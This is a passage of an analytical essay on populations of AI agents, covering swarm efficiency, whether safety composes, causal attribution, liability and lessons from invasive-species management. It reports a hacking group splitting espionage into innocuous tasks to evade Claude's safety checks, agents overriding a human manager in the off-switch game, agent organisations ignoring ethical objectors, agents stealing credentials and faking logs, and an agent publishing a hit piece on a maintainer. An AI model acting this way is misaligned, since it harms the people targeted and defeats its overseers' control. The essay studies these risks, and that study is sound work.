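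Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. How the agents were organized also mattered. By Kim and colleagues' measure, groups whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator that checked the work. A patchwork of agents that grew without a plan might have no such coordinator.

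### Larger teams

Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and chose where to look, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The agents that shared a forum used about four times as many tokens and found nearly 13 times as many flaws.

Much of the difference came from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the swarm found roughly five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, which Anthropic considers comparable. The swarm's rate would be higher if it excluded the tokens spent elsewhere, but the independent agents' 21 flaws are too few for a precise comparison. The two methods found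 only 12 flaws in common, and the swarm missed nine that the independent agents found with a quarter of the tokens.

A swarm could still have an advantage in a real attack even if its results per token are only equal. Anderson points out that agents working at the same time can do more before defenders respond, and that one agent can tell another what kind of weakness to look for. The ability of each agent also matters a great deal. When Anthropic ran a coordinated swarm on Opus 4.8 instead of the stronger Mythos Preview, the swarm found 41 flaws.

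Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also tried a job whose parts have to fit together, giving teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. As teams running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grew, the share of their proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell rapidly. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 team proposed 980, but many of these changes conflicted and the agents abandoned those.

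Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with much shared work. Giving agents fixed roles or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Better models may therefore solve the problem of coordinating 80 agents without making them good at the job.

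Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but this doesn't make eight the best team size, because each agent has less to do when more of them share a fixed job. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, whereas it would have stayed the same if sharing the work required no extra tokens. Tokens per agent also doesn't account for the quality of the software.

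### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the most impressive result from a large group of agents, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents, working at the same time, produced the proof in 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. On average, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent a message every 20 minutes, so they spent most of their time working rather than talking.

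OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The fluid problem's share would be about $6.5 million.

The run does not confirm the patchwork hypothesis, because its agents were not modestly capable. They ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model. They were also copies of one model (which OpenAI updated during the run) rather than specialists with different skills. OpenAI's staff did some of the coordinating. They gave separate groups different versions of the problem, supplied the solution to a related problem that about 100 agents had solved in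 50 hours, and passed useful ideas from one group to another.

OpenAI's account also doesn't compare the run with 10,000 isolated agents or with one agent given the same budget. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. So even if agents are no more efficient together than apart, a company with several million dollars can get about a century of one agent's work done in four days, a gain in speed that comparisons at equal cost leave out.

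### Whether safety composes

In engineering, a property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. Anderson argues that many safety properties don't compose, and cites a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude for espionage. One agent split the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and others carried them out. Each request could pass a safety check even though the whole operation would not. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reviews current methods for constraining agents and finds that none certifies a whole system of agents.

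Corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct an agent or switch it off, is a particularly important example. Researchers often study it with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the person will probably stop a harmful action. But the person sometimes makes mistakes, so a confident agent may prefer not to ask. Suppose the agent expects a benefit of μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if

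|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the game to two agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same manager. The paper sets σ and β to 1, so an agent on its own waits if it expects a benefit of at most 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. The table gives each agent's expected result, with the first agent's figure first.

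| First agent | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait (0.49 rather than 0.48). But when both are on and the second waits, the first does slightly better by acting (0.41 rather than 0.39). Once the first acts, the second also does better by acting (0.10 rather than 0.03). In the only equilibrium, both agents override the manager, although both expect a better result if they both wait. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

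A group of any number of corrigible agents is also corrigible if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues consider this an exception and found that corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible under many other ways of combining values. But their main analysis covers only two agents, which choose simultaneously and can't communicate. It also assumes that agents are corrigible because they are uncertain. A language model that accepts correction because its developer trained it to might not weigh its uncertainty at all.

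In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 jobs both to a single language-model agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Ten of the jobs were consulting proposals for clients such as a bank that wanted higher profits. The clients' problems were like those that had led real companies to break the law. The other two jobs were software projects: a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

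With Opus 4.1, organisations of agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. People who didn't know the source of each consulting proposal gave the organisations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. Single agents also refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in the automated ratings.

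Shen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to how the organisations divided the work. An agent asked only for a financial projection did not consider whether the plan was ethical. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped including the objectors. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced news recommender approved another agent's strategy for promoting as much misinformation as possible.

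A newer model removed most of this gap on two kinds of task but not on the third.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The OpenAI models in the experiments mostly showed no gap between their ethics scores alone and in organisations, though GPT-4.1 scored low even alone. Organisations ranged from 3 to 16 agents, and their size and structure made little difference. The experiments therefore show that dividing work among agents can make them act less ethically, but not that the problem gets worse as more agents join.

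### The case that many agents check one another

A large group may also be safer than a single powerful system, because a harmful plan is harder to keep secret when many agents know about it than when only one does. If each agent would independently report such a plan 1% of the time, a group of 300 would produce at least one report about 95% of the time.

A modest agent also controls very little. To seize anything important, it would need help from many other agents, most of which have owners who would lose out. If a supplier's agent tries to overcharge a shop, for example, the shop's agent has a reason to object. People can switch off a troublesome agent with little disruption if another can do its job, but they might hesitate to switch off a single system that ran half the economy.

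Although Tomašev and colleagues worry about patchwork AGI, they think a system of many agents might be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Regulators would find it easier to record and restrict the messages and payments between agents than to understand what happens inside one large model.

There is some evidence that agents restrain one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that when Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems, some began to cheat and others began to counter them. In the mind-virus experiments, some of the warned agents also restrained others.

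These checks are strongest when agents have different owners, run on different models and have conflicting aims. The agents in the July 2026 incident all worked for OpenAI, and none of the roughly 1,200 on the message board alerted a human. Even if each agent's independent chance of doing so had been only 0.25%, the chance of at least one alert would have been 95%.

Agents can also be less willing to wait for human approval when they have different owners. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two rival countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval. If one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. A system that expects the other to act therefore does better by acting, so both may act without approval, even though each would have waited if it were the only one able to act.

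Using different models matters because copies of one model may all stay silent. If the 300 agents in the earlier example always make the same choice, the chance of a report falls from 95% to 1%, and adding more copies doesn't raise it. A population with thousands of owners could still have this weakness if most of them use the same few models.

Conflicting aims among agents protect people only if some of those agents lose when people are harmed. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game were rivals, but they colluded because they all gained from high prices. The customers would have objected, but no agent in the game represented them.

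Even if people can switch off each agent individually, they may find it hard to stop a group. Stopping one of 10,000 agents that share a job removes 0.01% of the labour, and another can pick up its task. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to be able to stop the work an agent has delegated as well as the agent itself. To do that, overseers would need a record of which agents received the work and whether they passed it on.

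## Working out who caused the harm

A record of which agents received a piece of work also helps after something goes wrong, when someone has to work out which action caused the harm, which agent took it, and which person or company is responsible for that agent.

Suppose a shop's ordering agent buys 10,000 umbrellas instead of 100. The agent may have made an error in placing the order, or it may have relied on a mistaken weather forecast that it bought from another agent and had no reason to doubt. The shop may not know which agent wrote the forecast, because the seller could have passed the job on. If the shop identifies that agent, it still has to find whoever was running it.

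### Why the usual test fails in a crowd

Under the usual test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, all send heavy traffic to a hospital's booking site and it crashes. The site can cope with any one of them but crashes under any two. Without A, the other two would still have crashed it, and the same is true of B and C, so by the but-for test none of them caused the crash.

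The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this result. It imagines the agents joining one at a time, and measures how much harm each adds when it joins. It then averages the answer over every possible order. If v(S) is the harm that a group S would do by itself, agent i's share is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(agents before i, together with i) − v(agents before i)],

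where n is the number of agents and the sum covers all n! orders. In the example, v is 1 for any group of two or three agents and 0 otherwise.

| Order of joining | Agent that crashes the site |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each agent crashes the site in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility.

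The shares aren't always equal. Suppose A holds a stolen password, B and C each know a way to use it, and a break-in needs A and at least one of the others. A completes the group in four of the six orders in which the agents could join, and B and C in one each, so A gets two-thirds and the others a sixth each. Under the but-for test, only A would be to blame, since B and C could each have replaced the other.

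The but-for test can also assign too much blame. In the town with 300 restaurant tables, 15 assistants that each book 20 tables leave none for a person who phones later. If any one of them were absent, the caller would get a table, so each assistant is fully responsible under the test. If a sixteenth assistant is waiting to book whatever comes free, removing one of the 15 no longer helps the caller, and no assistant counts as a cause. Under the Shapley value, the share of each of the 15 falls only from 1/15 to 1/16. The sixteenth assistant also gets a 1/16 share even though it never got a table, which a court might reasonably reject.

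Software developers have started to use the method on agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies it to the steps of a single agent's work, where two mistakes may cause a failure only when they occur together. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses it to divide financial losses between an agent's decisions and faults in the systems around it.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical as the number of agents grows, because calculating them requires knowing what every possible group would have done. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 30 form more than a billion. Investigators can instead sample some of the orders in which agents could join the group, but they still need a reliable way to score each group. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a language model as the judge and ran it three times on the same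 answers. For about 22% of the scoring criteria, the three runs differed on at least one group.

A share of causation is also different from a share of fault. If A was booking an urgent appointment and B was trying to steal medical records, each still gets a third of the causation.

### Finding the agent and the step

To test whether AI models can find the source of a failure, researchers give them the log of a task that a group of agents got wrong. The best-known test, Who&When (2025), has 184 such logs. The model must name the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

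*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. One agent fetched a table of film rankings, a second compared it with another ranking, and the group answered that five films appeared in both, when the right answer was six. The table was correct, but the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*. It made this mistake at step 16, and the wrong answer appeared only at step 19.

Their method, DeFA, first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. The table compares it with the best results in the paper that introduced Who&When and with the same 2026 model, GLM-5.2, reading the whole log once.

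| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in the original paper (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, one reading of the log | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, selected logs | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step that caused a failure therefore came from a better procedure rather than a newer model. Accuracy also depends on the type of system. In *AgenTracer* (2025), GPT-4.1 found the right step in about 3% of failures from hand-built groups of agents and 22–30% of those from automatically built groups.

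The higher scores on the newer test should be read with some caution. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its designers made by replaying successful runs and inserting an error in each. The designers therefore know exactly where each error is, but inserting it can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple program could pick out 95–100% of the faulty steps in two of the systems by looking at the wording of one step at a time. The program never compared a step with the rest of the log, so it couldn't have checked whether the step was wrong.

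In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine points, so DeFA, which also uses models without it, probably doesn't depend much on the missing reasoning as a clue. The finding is more worrying for models trained specifically to find the agent at fault, such as the one in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That model beat a much larger one by 14 points on another test, but some of its skill may not carry over to real failures.

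A scoring method can also reward blaming every agent. In the Aegis benchmark, a model must identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that naming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only completely correct answers counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and naming every agent scored 1.5%.

All of these tests assume there is a correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

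In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this work than earlier tests suggested, because those tests marked reasonable answers as wrong. The models' rankings of the faulty steps matched the experts' rankings much more closely than random guesses would. On logs from hand-built systems, though, the best model scored only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing scores 0.13.

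### Running the events again

A log shows what happened before a failure, but not which events contributed to it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should restore the agent to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and let it run again. If a misleading message caused the failure, the agent should fail less often without it.

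The restored copy has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored runs always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who checked only that the repeats agreed would have trusted the wrong result. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers saved that too, every run matched the original.

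A company can do this with its own agents if it keeps enough data, but nobody can do it with a whole market, because the other agents belong to other people and their models may have changed since. Investigators there would have to rely on simulations and guess how the missing agents would have behaved.

### An agent with no known owner

Sometimes it's obvious what harmful act an agent committed but not who owns the agent. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the proposal. Willison (2026) reported on February 12 that the account had responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for "prejudice".

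The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, which had searched Shambaugh's earlier work for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Nobody had claimed responsibility at that point, and the agent was still active on GitHub. Shambaugh knew what had been published and which account had published it, but had nobody to hold responsible.

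The operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologised, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, had its own accounts and switched between several models. If those models came from different companies, each company probably had only part of the record of the agent's activity.

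Outsiders can't easily check this story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and points out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook. An operator who wanted to insult someone could write the post and blame the software.

### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier would work like a car's number plate. The agent would attach a code to every request it sent, with a digital signature that others couldn't forge. A registry would link the code to a record, which might include:

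- the person or company running the agent, and how to reach them;
- the model, its version and the dates of any changes;
- what the agent may do, such as how much it may spend;
- who gave it its current job, whether a person or another agent;
- earlier incidents, and whether the agent is still running.

How much of this is feasible depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under common rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. A company can start numbering its own agents right away, but on the open internet, websites would have to agree on a standard and refuse agents that didn't follow it. The study lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers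 and standards bodies still have to fill.

Identifiers can fail even where a standard exists. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove the code that attaches them. An agent can also steal someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and the log will then point to the victim. Registry entries can go out of date or name a company with no money and no staff. MJ Rathbun had an identifier, its GitHub account name, but that didn't show who was running the agent.

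Delegation creates more gaps in the record. If each handover between agents has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, an investigator can trace a job through five handovers 77% of the time, but through 20 only 36%. A company also has to choose how many of its agents share an identifying code. If 10,000 agents share one code, an investigator can tell who should pay for the harm, but not which agent made the mistake.

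A public registry would also reduce privacy. People might not want strangers to know which agent books their medical appointments. The registry could keep names confidential and release them only to a court, much as police can look up a car's owner when other drivers can't. Even perfect identifiers would show only that A, B and C had all sent traffic to the hospital, not which action caused the harm.

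### Who pays

Under negligence law, people are liable for harm if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Victims of a population-level failure have trouble proving either. An owner whose agent passed every test has probably taken reasonable care. Under the but-for test, a failure counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, and there may be no single owner whose failure meets that condition.

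Courts have faced the second problem before. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway had started a fire that may have merged with other fires before it burned the plaintiff's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fires might have been enough to cause it on their own. A similar rule would let a court hold the owners of all three agents responsible for the harm to the hospital's site.

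The court would then have to decide how much each owner owes. If owners are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them, and that owner has to recover the others' shares from them. This protects victims when some owners are bankrupt or missing. It can also make a large company pay for damage caused mostly by agents whose owners nobody can find.

Market-share liability applies when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. California's Supreme Court introduced it in 1980 for DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had made the same drug, and few daughters could prove which one had supplied their mothers. The court let them claim damages from the makers in proportion to each maker's sales. The rule suits agents that are nearly identical, such as copies of one open-weight model, but applying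 it requires reliable figures for how many agents each operator runs.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. If it applied to deployers (the people and companies that run agents), they would have to pay for the harm their agents caused even if they had been careful.

Suppose agents from three careless firms together cause $90,000 of damage. The firms run 50%, 30% and 20% of all such agents, and the smallest is bankrupt. In the table, the three are equally responsible, except under market-share liability.

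| Rule | What the victim has to prove | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, but-for test | Carelessness, without which there would have been no harm | $0 |
| Negligence, separate shares | Carelessness that was a substantial factor | $60,000 |
| Negligence, joint and several | Carelessness that was a substantial factor | $90,000 |
| Market share | That an agent of this kind did the damage, but not whose | $72,000 |
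| Strict, joint and several | That the agents caused the damage | $90,000 |

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to run fewer agents, because they pay for all the harm their agents do. A negligence court asks whether a company ran each agent carefully, and rarely whether it should have run so many. But the incentive under strict liability is weaker if owners split the damages equally and harm grows faster than the number of agents. If N agents do N² dollars of damage, 100 agents do $10,000, and each owner of one agent pays $100. Removing one agent would have prevented $199 of damage, so each owner pays for only about half of the harm that its agent added.

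### The EU's new rules

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a company selling software, including AI, will then be liable for defects without proof of carelessness, as a kettle maker already is. While the company still controls the software, it can also be liable for a bad update or for failing to provide a security update.

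Several parts of the law would help people harmed by agents. EUbusiness notes that there must always be a company within the EU from which a victim can claim, and that victims will have less to prove when a case is technically very complex. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with the product, so a seller couldn't always defend an agent by showing that it worked well alone.

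The directive still leaves out much of the harm that populations of agents might do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling agents under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. That excludes drivers who overpay for petrol because pricing agents collude. The directive would not have helped Shambaugh either, since it doesn't cover damage to reputation. It also exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business.

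The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) mainly covers companies that make and sell products, so a firm that merely runs an agent may fall outside it. National laws can still cover such firms, because the directive leaves room for other claims. It gives the example of strict liability for people who work with genetically engineered organisms.

The directive will also take effect unevenly. All 27 member states must put it into national law by December 9, but Januschewsky found on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Older products stay under the previous rules unless their makers substantially change them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This exception may not last long for agents that companies update every few weeks.

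A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal. In October, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* They discussed the case for a new attempt and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament was split over a new attempt.

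### Old problems and new ones

Much of this difficulty predates AI agents. If ten factories discharge waste into a river that can absorb the waste of five, no factory's waste alone would kill the fish, and a fisherman downstream can't tell whose waste arrived first. Hit-and-run drivers, like anonymous agents, can be hard to find. The law also has long experience of holding employers responsible for what their staff do, and owners for what their animals do, even when they didn't choose the harmful act.

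Agents are in some ways easier to investigate than factories, because they can leave a written record of nearly everything they do and their owners can sometimes run them again. But agents can also fake entries in those records, as some did in the July 2026 incident. Agents also change faster than factories, so the version that did the damage may no longer exist by the time anyone complains.

The cost of an investigation may matter more than any of this. Experts in a study by In and colleagues each took about 31 minutes to read a log from a hand-built system, and these logs averaged 33 steps. At that speed, one person would need about 1,100 hours to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged. An investigation on that scale is worthwhile after a major attack, but even having three experts read the log of a single failed task would cost about $155 at $100 an hour each,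 which is more than most people would lose from a bad restaurant booking.

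## What invasive species management teaches

Nobody knows which ship brought the zebra mussel to North America, and finding out would not remove the mussels. Invasive species managers therefore study how species arrive and how to remove them more than who is to blame. They have decades of records on what has worked, but nobody has such records for AI agents yet.

### The stages of an invasion

Biologists call a species alien if people have moved it outside its natural range, and invasive if it then spreads and does harm. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, a review for the world's governments, divide an invasion into four stages:

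- transport, when people carry a species to a new region, often by accident;
- introduction, when it escapes there or someone releases it;
- establishment, when its population can keep going without new arrivals;
- spread, when it moves beyond the places where it started.

The zebra mussel, a freshwater shellfish from the region around the Black and Caspian seas, went through all four stages. Ships pump water into their tanks to stay stable when they carry little cargo, and this ballast water can contain mussel larvae. Some ships emptied their tanks in the Great Lakes, and the mussels were already breeding there when biologists found them in 1988. Within about two years they had reached all five lakes, and boats and currents later took them down the Mississippi. The mussels block water pipes, and their shells cut swimmers. Roy and colleagues also link them to water bird deaths, because the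 mussels help pass botulinum toxin up the food chain.

### How numbers become an invasion

Most introductions fail. But if each has a chance p of starting a lasting population, and they don't affect each other, the chance that at least one of n introductions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each introduction has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, a hundred introductions have a 10% chance of at least one success, a thousand have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Making each introduction ten times less likely to succeed leaves the chance of at least one success about the same if there are also ten times as many introductions.

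This formula alone doesn't describe a population-level failure, because while the overall chance is small, the risk simply adds up, as it did with the faulty bookkeeping agents. The risk per individual rises only if individuals help each other. *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability* uses a version of the formula that allows for this. If each individual alone would fail with probability q, a group of s individuals succeeds with probability

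1 − q^(s^c).

If c is 1, the individuals don't affect each other. If c is greater than 1, larger groups do disproportionately well because of an Allee effect. Suppose q is 0.999 and c is 2. A hundred individuals that arrive separately have a 10% chance of at least one success. In ten groups of ten they have a 63% chance, and in one group of a hundred they are almost certain to succeed. A company that counted only the total number of escaped agents would miss this difference.

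Crowding can have the opposite effect. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, a study of ragweed, models each seed's chance of starting a population as p × n^D, where p is the chance for a seed arriving alone, n is the number of seeds, and D lies between −1 and 0. Each seed's chance therefore falls as more seeds arrive. If p is one in a thousand and D is −0.5, a thousand seeds together have a 3% chance of starting a population, compared with 63% without crowding. Agents that all tried to take over the same few computers might similarly get in each other's way.

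Experiments support the general idea that numbers matter. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of many kinds of plants and animals. In 11 experiments that recorded each success and failure, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11. This is close to what the simplest formula predicts when success is rare. If the starting chance is 1%, the formula multiplies the odds by about 10.5.

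Whether a species established itself depended most on whether people released closer to 10 individuals or closer to 100. Cassey and colleagues conclude that releases must be kept below 10 individuals for anyone to be fairly confident that a species won't establish itself, and that only keeping it out completely removes the risk. Their range of 10 to 100 is no guide to how many AI agents it would take to establish a population, since an agent doesn't need to find a mate or survive a winter.

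A single p is also hard to define for a mixture of species. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note in a report on ballast water that the link between the number of organisms released and the risk of invasion is easiest to estimate for one species. The thousands of different agents that use an online service are more like the mixture of species in a ballast tank than like one species.

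### How many newcomers do harm

According to the "tens rule", a rule of thumb from the 1980s and 1990s, about 10% of introduced species establish themselves, and about 10% of those become invasive. If the rule held for every group, 100 of every 1,000 introduced species would establish themselves and ten would become invasive.

Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide, of which more than 3,500, almost a tenth, do documented harm. The proportion ranges from 6% of plants to 22% of invertebrates, so the overall average fits the second step partly by coincidence.

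The tens rule is less accurate for individual locations. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), from a US climate research centre, summarises a study of more than 12,000 plant species at hundreds of locations. On average, 17–25% of a location's established alien plants were invasive. The figure was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands. These averages may be higher than the worldwide 6% because a widespread invader is counted again in every place it reaches. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* reviewed the evidence for six leading ideas in the field and placed the tens rule among the three with weaker support.

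So even for plants, the share that does harm depends heavily on where the plants arrive. It would be a mistake to assume that a fixed share of AI agents, such as a tenth, will cause trouble.

### The cost of acting late

*Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) added up the reliably recorded costs of invasions since 1960. Damage came to $1,131 billion and management to $95 billion. Of the management spending, $2.8 billion went to keeping species out and $72.7 billion to dealing with them after they arrived. On average, countries began managing a species 11 years after its first recorded damage.

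Some of the later spending went on species that nobody could have kept out, so the small sum spent on prevention doesn't prove that prevention is cheaper. Cuthbert and colleagues also estimate that delays cost the world about $1.2 trillion, but this figure comes from a model fitted to worldwide totals, in which 2004 alone accounts for almost a fifth of all recorded damage.

More direct evidence comes from a chapter by Rejmánek and Pitcairn in *Turning the tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), a book on removing invasive species. They examined 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

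| Area when first measured (hectares) | Infestations | Eradicated by 2000 | Average hours of work if eradicated | Average hours so far if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 15 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 7 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 14 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 13 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 0% | none eradicated | 42,751 |

At the chapter's rate of $96 an hour, eradicating one of the smallest weed infestations cost about $6,000. Each of the largest had already cost about $4.1 million and had not been eradicated.

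Some of the unfinished projects may have succeeded later, and a few categories contain very few cases. Area is also only a rough measure of the number of weeds. In the three successful projects that covered more than 100 hectares, the weeds were so scattered that workers had to treat less than one hectare in each. If agents are similar, a few dozen spread across the internet might be easier to remove than thousands inside one company, provided somebody could find them.

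Invasive animals have been easier to eradicate on islands. Roy and colleagues report 1,550 documented attempts on 998 islands over the last century, 88% of them successful. Rats on an island have nowhere to go, and the sea keeps others from replacing them. No attempt to remove an established alien species from the sea itself has fully succeeded. Results on land are mixed, and *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* notes that people often prescribe eradication for weeds but seldom achieve it. By analogy, AI agents would probably be easier to remove from a company network with no outside connections than from the open internet.

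### Early detection and rapid response

The usual advice is to keep a species out if possible, and otherwise to find it early and remove it before it spreads. This takes preparation, because a government that first has to decide who is in charge and who will pay can lose the weeks that matter most. The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. Before anything arrives, list the species most likely to do harm and agree on who will respond.
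2. Watch the likely entry points, and make it easy for the public to report unusual plants and animals. Biologists can also test water for traces of a species' DNA without catching a single animal.
3. When something turns up, search the surrounding area to find out how far it has spread.
4. Stop it from moving, and then remove it.
5. Keep coming back. California's agriculture department declares a weed eradicated only after three years in a row without finding a plant.

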